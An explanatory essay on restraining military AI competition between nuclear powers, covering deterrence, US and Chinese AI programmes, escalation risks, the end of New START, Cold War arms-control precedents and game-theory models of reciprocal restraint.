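# Restraining military AI competition between nuclear powers

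## What the nuclear powers are competing over and what restraint means

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The three with the largest arsenals, the United States, Russia and China, are building artificial intelligence (AI) into their weapons, intelligence work and command systems, and each fears what a rival could do with a lead. Restraint means limiting this competition, or the harm it could do in a crisis, without counting on winning it. The subject grew out of nuclear arms control and takes most of its vocabulary from that field.

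### Deterrence and what could upset it

Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on the threat of retaliation. A state that could destroy its rival's cities will still hold back if it expects enough of the rival's weapons to survive and strike in return. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos.

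To retaliate, a state needs more than surviving missiles. Someone has to detect the attack, someone with authority has to decide how to respond, and the order has to reach the crews. The people, sensors, networks and procedures that do this make up nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A state that loses its NC3 may be unable to use the weapons it has left, so an attack on warning satellites or command bunkers can look like the start of a nuclear war, even if the attacker has only conventional aims.

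Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces quickly. It can fail in a crisis, when a leader believes he will lose his missiles unless he fires them. It can also fail slowly in peacetime, even if nobody wants war, through what political scientists call the security dilemma. One state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less safe, the rival responds in kind, and both spend more without becoming more secure. For example, a state may see its satellite network for tracking mobile missiles as purely protective, while its rival sees a threat to its own ability to retaliate.

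With AI, the dilemma also affects testing. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes how a military that suspects its rival of rushing an AI system into service has a reason to shorten its own tests. If both sides reason this way, both end up with poorly tested systems.

### Four military uses of AI

"Military AI" is too broad a term to be much use in arguments about limits. CNAS compares AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine, describing it as a general-purpose technology and saying that each of its applications could help or harm stability. Four of these applications come up constantly, and people often confuse them.

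An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, and much of what armies buy as autonomous falls somewhere in between. The largest current American effort is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Its planners intend to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Despite its name, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities", which could include remotely piloted machines.

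A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions that a person formally takes. Most AI targeting works this way, with software proposing or ranking targets and an officer approving them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during the American operation against Iran in 2026. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer example of what developers want to build. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover such software as long as a person formally takes the decision.

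Intelligence and early-warning systems sort sensor data and need not recommend anything. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a summary in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty of a report by the US government's audit office, says that American intelligence agencies already use AI to search satellite images and video for military objects, and that the US Space Force is introducing it to tell disguised weapons in orbit from ordinary debris. Warning of a nuclear attack is the hardest case because machine learning generally needs large sets of examples, as CNAS points out, and for an event this rare they may not exist.

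Cyber operations break into, disrupt or defend computer networks. They matter to nuclear stability because NC3 depends on networks, so an intruder looking for conventional military secrets may end up inside a system that also carries nuclear orders. A US Army team worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build an AI agent (a program that carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision). The agent cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the officer who led the team, quoted in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Argumenty i Fakty reported that US Cyber Command is also developing a system of such agents with Johns Hopkins University.

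### What the three largest powers are fielding

American policy is the easiest to document because Hegseth put it in writing. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as one of three memoranda dated that day, which Hegseth followed with a speech and an "AI Acceleration" press release. People commonly call the whole package the AI Acceleration Strategy.

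The stated aim is "Military AI Dominance", to be achieved by making the armed forces "AI-first". One of seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting, and a third, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Hegseth wants vendors to deliver new models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers", and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

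Hegseth's memorandum told the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means the fit between what an AI system does and what its operators intend. That instruction makes the security dilemma over testing official policy. In 2021 CNAS thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, because military spending on AI was modest and looked like the routine adoption of new technology. The memorandum's deadlines, waivers and monthly measurement of deployment speed are evidence that something has changed since then. Hegseth's references to a race would not be enough on their own, because leaders were already talking that way in 2021. The unclassified text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it refers to a classified annex.

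China's equivalent term is "intelligentised" warfare. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) spent years linking its forces through networks, which it called "informatisation", and now wants to build AI and automation into them as well. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) traces the goal to the top leadership. Xi Jinping called in 2022 for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", and the PLA has set milestones for 2027, its centenary, and for 2035. The PLA is working on decision support for commanders, software that selects and tracks targets at sea, in the air and in space, uncrewed vehicles, and cyber security. Chinese writers speak of "overtaking on the curve", which means using a change in technology to pass a stronger competitor. Yuan judges that China has not yet passed the United States in military AI but is closing the gap rapidly.

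There is less evidence about Russia. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, counts its military among the three racing to integrate AI into conventional forces and nuclear command and control, but he names no Russian system. Moscow's stated aims are clearer on nuclear weapons. In October 2026, its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent arms talks and insisted that they take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

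Washington and Beijing both say they want human control as well as speed. The Chinese account of Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington said that AI must stay under human control. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with "Super Intelligence" (SI), the administration's official term for AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the two governments have not settled what human control would require of a commander.

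### Four routes from AI to escalation

A dispute escalates when it moves to a higher level of violence, in the worst case to nuclear use. Analysts distinguish between inadvertent escalation, caused by a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw, and accidental escalation, caused by an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. AI might contribute to either, and analysts describe four main ways this could happen.

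Compressed decision time means that leaders or commanders have less time to judge a situation before they must act. A ballistic missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so decision time was already short before AI. Faster weapons and faster planning on one side could shorten it further for the other. Some American writers call the extreme case, in which combat moves too quickly for people to follow, "hyperwar", and some Chinese writers call it "battlefield singularity".

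Another route is false or misread information. A warning system may report an attack that is not happening, a language model may include a made-up detail in an intelligence summary, or an enemy may feed either one bad data. Correct information can also be misread. Chinese analysts whom Yuan surveys add that neither side can easily work out why the other's AI reached a conclusion, which makes the other's next move harder to predict. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lets such mistakes move up the chain of command.

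The third risk is delegating authority to machines. Even when it works as designed, an autonomous patrol boat may fire because its instructions cover the situation it meets, where a human captain would have waited. CNAS gives the example of an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, which any officer understands but the systems of 2021 could not interpret. A commander who sends out such machines has decided part of his response before he knows what the crisis will look like.

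Finally, AI may threaten retaliatory forces. If better sensors and analysis let one state find another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state may doubt that it could still strike back. It might disperse its weapons, put them on higher alert, build more of them or plan to fire early. A state that believes its forces are exposed might take these steps even before the capability exists. Chinese writers raise this fear about American surveillance in particular, because long-range conventional weapons could destroy whatever the surveillance found.

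### Nuclear arms control after New START

All this is happening at a bad moment for nuclear diplomacy, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries signed it in 2010 and extended it in 2021. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it also capped launchers at 800 and allowed 18 inspections a year. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023 because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its sites.

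In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if Washington did the same. Accounts differ on whether Trump turned him down or never answered. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, suspects that Putin mostly wanted to save money for the war in Ukraine. She notes that his offer left out the inspections and data exchanges, some of the most valuable parts of the treaty, and that Russia has been developing strategic weapons the treaty's limits don't cover.

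Shortly after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* found no treaty limits, tacit understandings or negotiations between the two countries, for the first time since the 1970s. The handshake deal either never existed or had run out by then. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding miscalculation remain in force, including one from 1971, but they do not limit the size of arsenals.

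The obstacle both governments talk about most is who should take part. The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement. China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, by the estimate Messmer gives, but Beijing refuses three-way talks on reductions, arguing that it still has far fewer weapons than the United States and Russia. Russia wants Britain and France included. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). In December there were still no negotiations in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

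### What restraint means

Arms control here means an agreed limit on the possession, deployment or use of weapons. New START is an example, and it included verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping a limit. Confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary, reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. In reciprocal restraint, which needs no treaty, one state adopts a limit first and continues or extends it if its rival does the same. Putin proposed roughly this for the New START ceilings. CNAS sees signs that the Cold War superpowers practised tacit restraint of this kind over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons.

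Analysts define arms control and confidence-building differently. Messmer, following the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, counts confidence-building as a form of arms control, and CNAS counts some unilateral steps as confidence-building. Broad definitions serve a diplomatic purpose, since a government that will not sign a treaty may still accept something smaller under the same heading, but narrow ones make it easier to see what a government has given up. At their September 2026 summit, for example, the United States and China agreed on an SI Dialogue and a communication channel for SI incidents. The commentary site War on the Rocks (2026) classes these as confidence-building rather than arms control because they would not slow AI development in either country and would include no means of verification or enforcement.

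AI is also harder to limit by treaty than missiles are. Inspectors could visit missile bases and look at warheads, but states are unlikely to hand over their software. Governments are also unsure how large the military advantage from AI will be, so they have reason to refuse limits they might later regret.

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some think a state should seek an advantage first and bargain, if at all, from a position of strength. Advocates of reciprocal restraint want one government to take a limited step alone and see whether its rival matches it. Others would leave forces as they are and work on hotlines, notifications and rules for incidents. Supporters of agreed limits want to prohibit particular uses, above all certain autonomous weapons and the delegation of nuclear launch decisions to AI. Others propose indirect pressure through controls on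 advanced chips, the conditions AI companies set for military customers, or threats to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects. Governments can combine these approaches. In January 2026 the Trump administration set out to achieve military AI dominance, and in September it agreed to an incident channel with its main competitor.

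## The case for seeking an advantage first

Trump administration officials see no contradiction between those two decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, said in May 2026 that the two governments could hold useful talks "because we are in the lead". He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). On this view, a government should secure its advantage first and discuss limits later, if at all.

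Other opponents of early restraint think the danger is exaggerated. They argue that no leader would let a machine decide on nuclear war, and that the so-called arms race is mostly the ordinary adoption of a new technology. People often treat these as one objection, but they rest on different assumptions and partly conflict.

### Why a lead should come first

The simplest version of the argument is that strength prevents war. Hegseth said the administration's 2027 defence budget would "create peace through strength" (Edwards, 2026, *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*). After meeting Xi in November, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused to work on safety, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted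 by the legal site Lawfare).

Hegseth has also described what a lead would involve. When he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he pointed to Ukraine and argued that American forces must develop, test and modify autonomous systems as fast as warfare changes. He intends to test them in exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In his January memorandum for the Department of War, he also ordered a project to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The phrase is obscure but seems to mean using AI to measure how an adversary reacts to American moves.

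Chinese leaders also want to lead. When Xi called for unmanned intelligent forces in 2022, in the statement Yuan quotes, he also called for a powerful "strategic deterrence" force. Chinese analysts expect whoever moves first in AI to gain an advantage. Xi speaks differently in public about rules for AI, and said in July 2026 that it should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A country that is behind has an obvious interest in opposing dominance by one country, though Xi may also mean what he said.

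A serious argument for seeking an advantage first starts from uncertainty about how useful AI will be in war. A government that accepts a limit now may give up more than it realises, and it may also write the wrong limit. CNAS notes that governments around 1900 foresaw the dangers of poison gas and aerial bombing, but often wrote rules that did not suit those weapons as they matured.

Another argument for seeking an advantage first is that a rival could promise to limit its military AI and secretly keep developing it, leaving the side that kept its promise behind. Falling behind might have been tolerable with older weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in the magazine AI Frontiers, points out that Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912 and still fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland. With AI, the commentary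 argues, policymakers treat falling behind as total defeat, perhaps a permanent one. Whether or not a lead could be that decisive, the fear that it could be is enough to make restraint look reckless.

Even a small risk of cheating can make a limit not worth agreeing to. Suppose a government gains 1 unit if both sides keep the limit and loses 20 if only its rival cheats. If the chance of cheating is p, agreeing is worth (1 − p) − 20p on average, which is negative if p is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A government with a comfortable lead loses less if it is cheated, so it can accept a higher risk. Proponents therefore advise getting ahead before bargaining.

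The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The calculation assumes that refusing the limit leads to no loss, although unrestrained competition causes losses too. If those come to 5 units, the government should accept the limit unless the chance of cheating exceeds about 29 per cent. The calculation also assumes a loss of 20, which might be plausible for a ban on military AI in general but is much too high for a rule that people must decide on nuclear use, because a state that keeps such a rule gives up very little. Bessent seems to accept this distinction. He told an interviewer in November that requiring a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", while insisting that the United States must stay ahead in the race.

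Events in 2026 are consistent with Bessent's claim that China agreed to talk because of the American lead, but they do not prove it. Beijing had its own reasons to talk, including the fears of escalation that Yuan found among Chinese analysts. A country can use its lead to secure limits on a rival only if it is willing to trade part of that lead, and Washington has shown little sign of this. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two Cold War cases show why willingness to trade part of a lead matters.

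### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO had no land-based missile of similar range. On 12 December 1979 its ministers decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. In the same decision they offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons.

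The talks opened in November 1981. President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have any missiles of this kind, and the Soviet Union refused. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. It returned for wider negotiations in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones, with inspectors watching.

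The 1987 INF Treaty is the best historical evidence for negotiating from strength. Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington, and it would have had little reason to do so if NATO had cancelled its deployment. But NATO was behind in this class of weapon when it decided to deploy. It threatened to catch up and offered to negotiate four years before the first missile arrived, so the case supports a conditional threat better than it supports seeking an advantage first. Gorbachev's wish to reduce the military burden on the Soviet economy also mattered, and nobody knows what a more traditional Soviet leader would have signed. The deployment also led to more than a year without nuclear arms talks between the superpowers, while Soviet leaders feared that the Pershings could reach their command posts within minutes.

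This would be difficult to repeat with software. Moscow knew how many missiles NATO planned, roughly where they would go and when they would arrive, and NATO could have called them off. Under Hegseth's plan for constant model updates, the United States would have no single deployment to trade for a concession. Private companies own most of the models and also sell them to civilians. An inspector can watch a crew destroy a missile, but can't tell from the deletion of one copy of a program whether other copies remain.

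### Multiple warheads and SALT

The other case went badly for the side that was ahead. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) allow one missile to carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States began flight tests in August 1968, several years before the Soviet Union. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs mainly to get through Soviet missile defences, but critics saw that they would also make a first strike more attractive. An attacker with single-warhead missiles needs at least one missile for every silo it destroys, but with ten warheads per missile and two aimed at each silo, 100 missiles can threaten 500 silos.

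The United States and the Soviet Union had a chance to ban MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a separate target) in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. In April 1970 each proposed a ban that the other was unlikely to accept. The United States wanted to ban testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but still allow testing, which would have let it catch up. The United States put its first MIRVed missiles into service that June. The SALT agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads.

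The Soviet Union flight-tested MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them in the mid-1970s. Soviet land-based missiles were generally larger than American ones, so they could carry more warheads. By the late 1970s, American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American missile silos. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of SALT from the White House, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

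The United States led for about five years without securing a limit, and the technology then became an American worry. Washington was not solely to blame. A ban in 1970 would have left the United States with a tested technology and the Soviet Union without one, so Moscow might have refused any version of it. Bargaining from a lead is generally difficult because the side that is behind sees a freeze as an agreement to stay behind. China's refusal to join three-way talks on nuclear reductions follows the same logic.

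AI differs from MIRVs in two ways, one supporting each camp. MIRVs needed flight tests, which the other side could observe from a distance, so a test ban would have been fairly easy to check. AI developers can test a system inside a data centre, so the advocates of advantage are right that agreeing to limit AI would be riskier. But a lead in AI may also be shorter. Bessent himself complains that Chinese developers "distill" American models, meaning they train their own systems on those models' output, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He wants to protect the lead by restricting advanced chips. If that fails, the United States could face the capabilities it declined to limit sooner than it did with MIRVs.

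### Would any leader hand over the nuclear decision?

Those who think the danger is overstated begin with a political argument. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that no president would let a machine make the most important decision of his life, and that voters would punish anyone who suggested it. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds authority over nuclear weapons.

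According to the commentary, nuclear planners also have less use for AI than armies do, because they mostly choose large, fixed targets in advance. Armies want it for fast campaigns against moving targets, such as the war with Iran, in which American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Using AI for such decisions would also be technically difficult, because no data exist from which a system could learn to fight a nuclear war, and an enemy might manipulate the system's inputs.

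All this makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that a government would formally give an AI the power to launch. Leaders have delegated before when they feared that an attack would kill them or cut them off. President Dwight Eisenhower gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies, and the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to help a surviving crew order retaliation if the leadership was dead. People kept the final decision in both cases, which supports the commentary's main claim, but the same fear could return if AI made command posts easier to find.

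The argument also covers only part of the nuclear risk, because a president who keeps sole authority can still act on a false warning. The commentary accepts this, and argues that AI is already making nuclear war more likely by intensifying an arms race, spreading deception and enabling weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. It recommends better defences, education for leaders and limits on hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre to avoid detection. It therefore gives little support to pursuing an AI lead without restraint.

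### Arms race or ordinary adoption

The milder claim, which CNAS made in 2021, is that militaries are simply adopting a new technology. If that is right, falling somewhat behind is no catastrophe and the loss in the cheating calculation is less heavy, which weakens the case for seeking a lead first.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre, who also co-wrote the CNAS report, uses a rough test for an arms race from earlier scholarship. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and the test for an arms race is growth of more than 10 per cent. Scharre has since told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, and that the real contest is over which military can adopt it well.

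The 2027 budget request is far above the yardstick. The administration asked for $1.5 trillion, an increase of 42 per cent before adjusting for inflation, but about $350 billion of that depended on a separate package. Hegseth was still urging Congress to pass the package as of 30 September, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. Without it, the increase would be about 9 per cent. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* proposes adding some $92 billion to the regular request, which would bring the increase back over 10 per cent. But the committee puts defence at 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

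Spending on drones and on defences against them is a better guide to investment in AI, although many drones need little of it. The request is for more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level. One budget line, for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, rises from about $225 million to about $55 billion. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* explains that this line covers procurement, research, training and upkeep across several services, so the tripling is a safer figure than the line's apparent 240-fold increase.

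CNAS's phrase "relatively modest" no longer describes what the Pentagon wants to spend on autonomy. The contrast between racing and adopting has also weakened, because Hegseth treats adoption itself as the race. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes his strategy as a bet that whoever learns and fields fastest will win, and Hegseth's own memorandum refers to "the AI arms race".

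It is less clear that China and the United States are driving up each other's budgets, as Scharre's use of the term requires. China's published defence budget grew by a little over 7 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, which is fast but below the threshold, though the published figure probably omits some spending. Part of the American increase is a response to cheap drones in Ukraine and the Middle East and would make sense even if China had no military AI programme. In any case, the pressure to shorten tests, which worried CNAS, does not depend on budgets and can build while AI is still a small share of military spending.

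## Unilateral steps that invite a matching step

A government worried that both sides are rushing their tests of military AI can lengthen its own tests, announce the change and see whether its rival follows, without waiting for a treaty. Strategists worked out the theory behind such steps around 1960, and Washington and Moscow then applied it to nuclear weapons several times. The results were mixed and depended heavily on which step a government chose.

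### Bargaining through actions

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin (1961), in *Strategy and Arms Control*, defined arms control to include "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Their definition covers reciprocal restraint as well as treaties. Restraint without a treaty needs no ratification and can change as weapons change, but both sides may be unsure exactly what it covers.

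Schelling called it tacit bargaining when rivals show each other through their actions which limits they will keep. During the Korean War, American bombers mostly stayed out of China and Chinese aircraft left American bases in Japan alone, without any signed agreement. Schelling noticed that such limits tend to be simple. Soldiers on both sides can recognise "no gas" at once, but "some gas" leaves them guessing about how much and against whom. Similarly, "no armed drones without a remote pilot" would work better as a tacit limit on AI than "an appropriate amount of human judgment", which two governments could both claim to respect while doing very different things.

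The psychologist Charles Osgood (1962) turned the idea into a procedure in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, usually shortened to GRIT. In condensed form, a government following it should:

1. State publicly that it wants to reduce tension and will take a series of steps to do so.
2. Announce each step in advance, with a date.
3. Invite the rival to respond, without demanding a promise first or dictating what the response should be.
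4. Carry out the step on schedule, in a way the rival can see for itself.
5. Continue for a while with small steps even if the rival does nothing.
6. Take larger risks if the rival responds. If the rival exploits a step, resist that particular move and then renew the offer.
7. Keep its second-strike capability and enough conventional forces to defend itself throughout.

The third rule separates GRIT from an ordinary conditional offer, such as Putin's on New START. Under Osgood's procedure, Russia would have announced that it was keeping the treaty's ceilings for a fixed period, shown some evidence of this and waited. Messmer doubted Putin's motives but saw his offer as a chance to preserve a minimum of mutual restraint. The experts she surveyed wanted confidence-building measures to go with it but thought such measures were unlikely to succeed.

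### A worked example

The previous section's calculation about cheating treated keeping a limit as a one-time choice. Governments usually face this choice repeatedly, so one that cheats today also risks losing what it would have gained from later restraint. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Each round, two states choose whether to restrain a weapon or compete. If both restrain, each gets R = 3. If both compete, each gets P = 1. A state that secretly competes while the other restrains gets T = 5, and the other gets S = 0. The victim discovers the cheating with probability q, and if it does, both compete in every later round. The discount factor d is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low for a government that cares little about the future or doubts that the rivalry will last.

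Cheating once brings an immediate gain of T − R = 2. If the other side finds out, the cheat loses R − P = 2 in every later round, and those losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) today. Restraint therefore holds if q times that loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives:

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

With d = 0.8, restraint holds if the chance of detection is at least 0.25 per round. With d = 0.6, the chance must be at least 0.67. Below d = 0.5, even certain detection is not enough. Restraint is therefore much harder to sustain when a government expects a permanent AI lead to arrive soon, because it sees a larger gain from cheating and has less reason to care about later rounds.

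False alarms make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that even when both states are honest, there is a 5 per cent chance each round that one wrongly concludes the other has cheated. If they then compete permanently, restraint lasts 20 rounds on average. The temptation to cheat also grows, because honest behaviour no longer protects a state from punishment. With d = 0.8, the chance of an alarm when a state cheats must now be at least 35 per cent to deter cheating.

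One remedy is to punish for a limited time. If the two states compete for three rounds after an alarm and then return to restraint, they show restraint in about 87 per cent of rounds (20 of every 23), despite the false alarms. But this punishment deters cheating less than a threat to end restraint for good, so a government that wants to forgive mistakes needs a higher chance of detecting cheating, about 0.61.

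In tit-for-tat, a player copies the other's last move, so one misread move can set off a long exchange of retaliation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992) studied a more generous version that sometimes cooperates after the other side has defected. With the payoffs used here, forgiving about one defection in three worked best. Osgood's sixth rule, under which a government resists a particular provocation and then tries again, has the same purpose.

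Psychologists tested GRIT by having volunteers, mostly students, play games like this against a partner whose moves the experimenter had programmed. Svenn Lindskold, who ran many of these experiments, reviewed the research in 1978 and found that announcing a cooperative move before making it produced more cooperation than making it unannounced. In an experiment he ran with Michael Collins the same year, GRIT also did better than tit-for-tat. A 1983 study by Lindskold and colleagues found that GRIT worked even on people who had started out competitively.

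These experiments support Osgood's advice to announce steps and keep to them. They are weaker evidence that a rival government would respond, because the students could see every move, had little to lose and did not have to explain a concession to a general staff or a legislature.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries carried on with their planned tests. In August, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing before that date, exploded two more bombs in early November and then stopped.

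None of the three countries tested a nuclear weapon for almost 34 months, even though they had no treaty or inspectors. Then, on 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Moscow announced that it would resume testing. It tested two days later, and the United States resumed underground testing on 15 September. In October, Moscow exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons.

A test series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it while their government still observed the moratorium. The understanding covered explosions, which other countries could often detect, but not preparations. It was also vague about what counted as a test. American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which Washington did not count as tests. A pledge not to deploy some form of military AI would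 also leave preparations uncovered, so a government could keep its word while finishing the system and training the crews.

### Kennedy's steps in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also announced new test-ban talks in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Nikita Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said the Soviet Union had stopped producing strategic bombers.

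The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In October Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union, and both governments supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1967) called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a test of ideas like Osgood's. It fits them fairly well, because Kennedy announced a visible step without waiting for a promise and the exchange then spread to other subjects. But other conditions also favored restraint, which makes the test less conclusive. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, their diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and both countries had finished large test series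 in 1962, so they gave up less by pausing than they would have a year earlier. Nobody verified Khrushchev's claim about bombers, and the concession was probably small, since Soviet planners were relying increasingly on missiles.

Kennedy's choice of atmospheric tests was important because aircraft and ground stations could pick up the radioactive debris, so each side could check the other without entering its territory. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on inspections.

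### The initiatives of 1991–92

The largest withdrawals came at the end of the Cold War and mainly involved tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons intended for use on or near a battlefield.

| Date | Leader | Main steps announced |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1991 | George H. W. Bush | Destroy about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for short-range Lance missiles; take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines; take bombers off alert |
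| 5 October 1991 | Mikhail Gorbachev | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles; take tactical weapons off ships and submarines; take bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert; stop testing for a year |
| 28 January 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Stop building B-2 bombers at 20; cancel a new small long-range missile; stop making the newest submarine-missile warheads |
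| 29 January 1992 | Boris Yeltsin | Confirm Gorbachev's pledges; destroy a third of sea-based tactical warheads and half of those for anti-aircraft missiles and tactical aircraft |

Gorbachev replied to Bush in eight days, whereas the START treaty they had signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate. By May 1992, the Soviet Union and then Russia had moved their tactical warheads out of the other Soviet republics. Bush announced that July that the United States had finished bringing home its ground-based and naval tactical nuclear weapons. Estimates of how many weapons the two sides withdrew run as high as 17,000.

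Nobody knows the true figure. The pledges included no inspections or exchange of data, and outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000 warheads. American satellites could photograph trains and storage sites, but could not show how many warheads were inside or whether workers had dismantled them. In 2004 a senior American official said that Russia had not fully kept its commitments. Moscow disagreed, and also argued that the pledges were goodwill gestures with no legal force.

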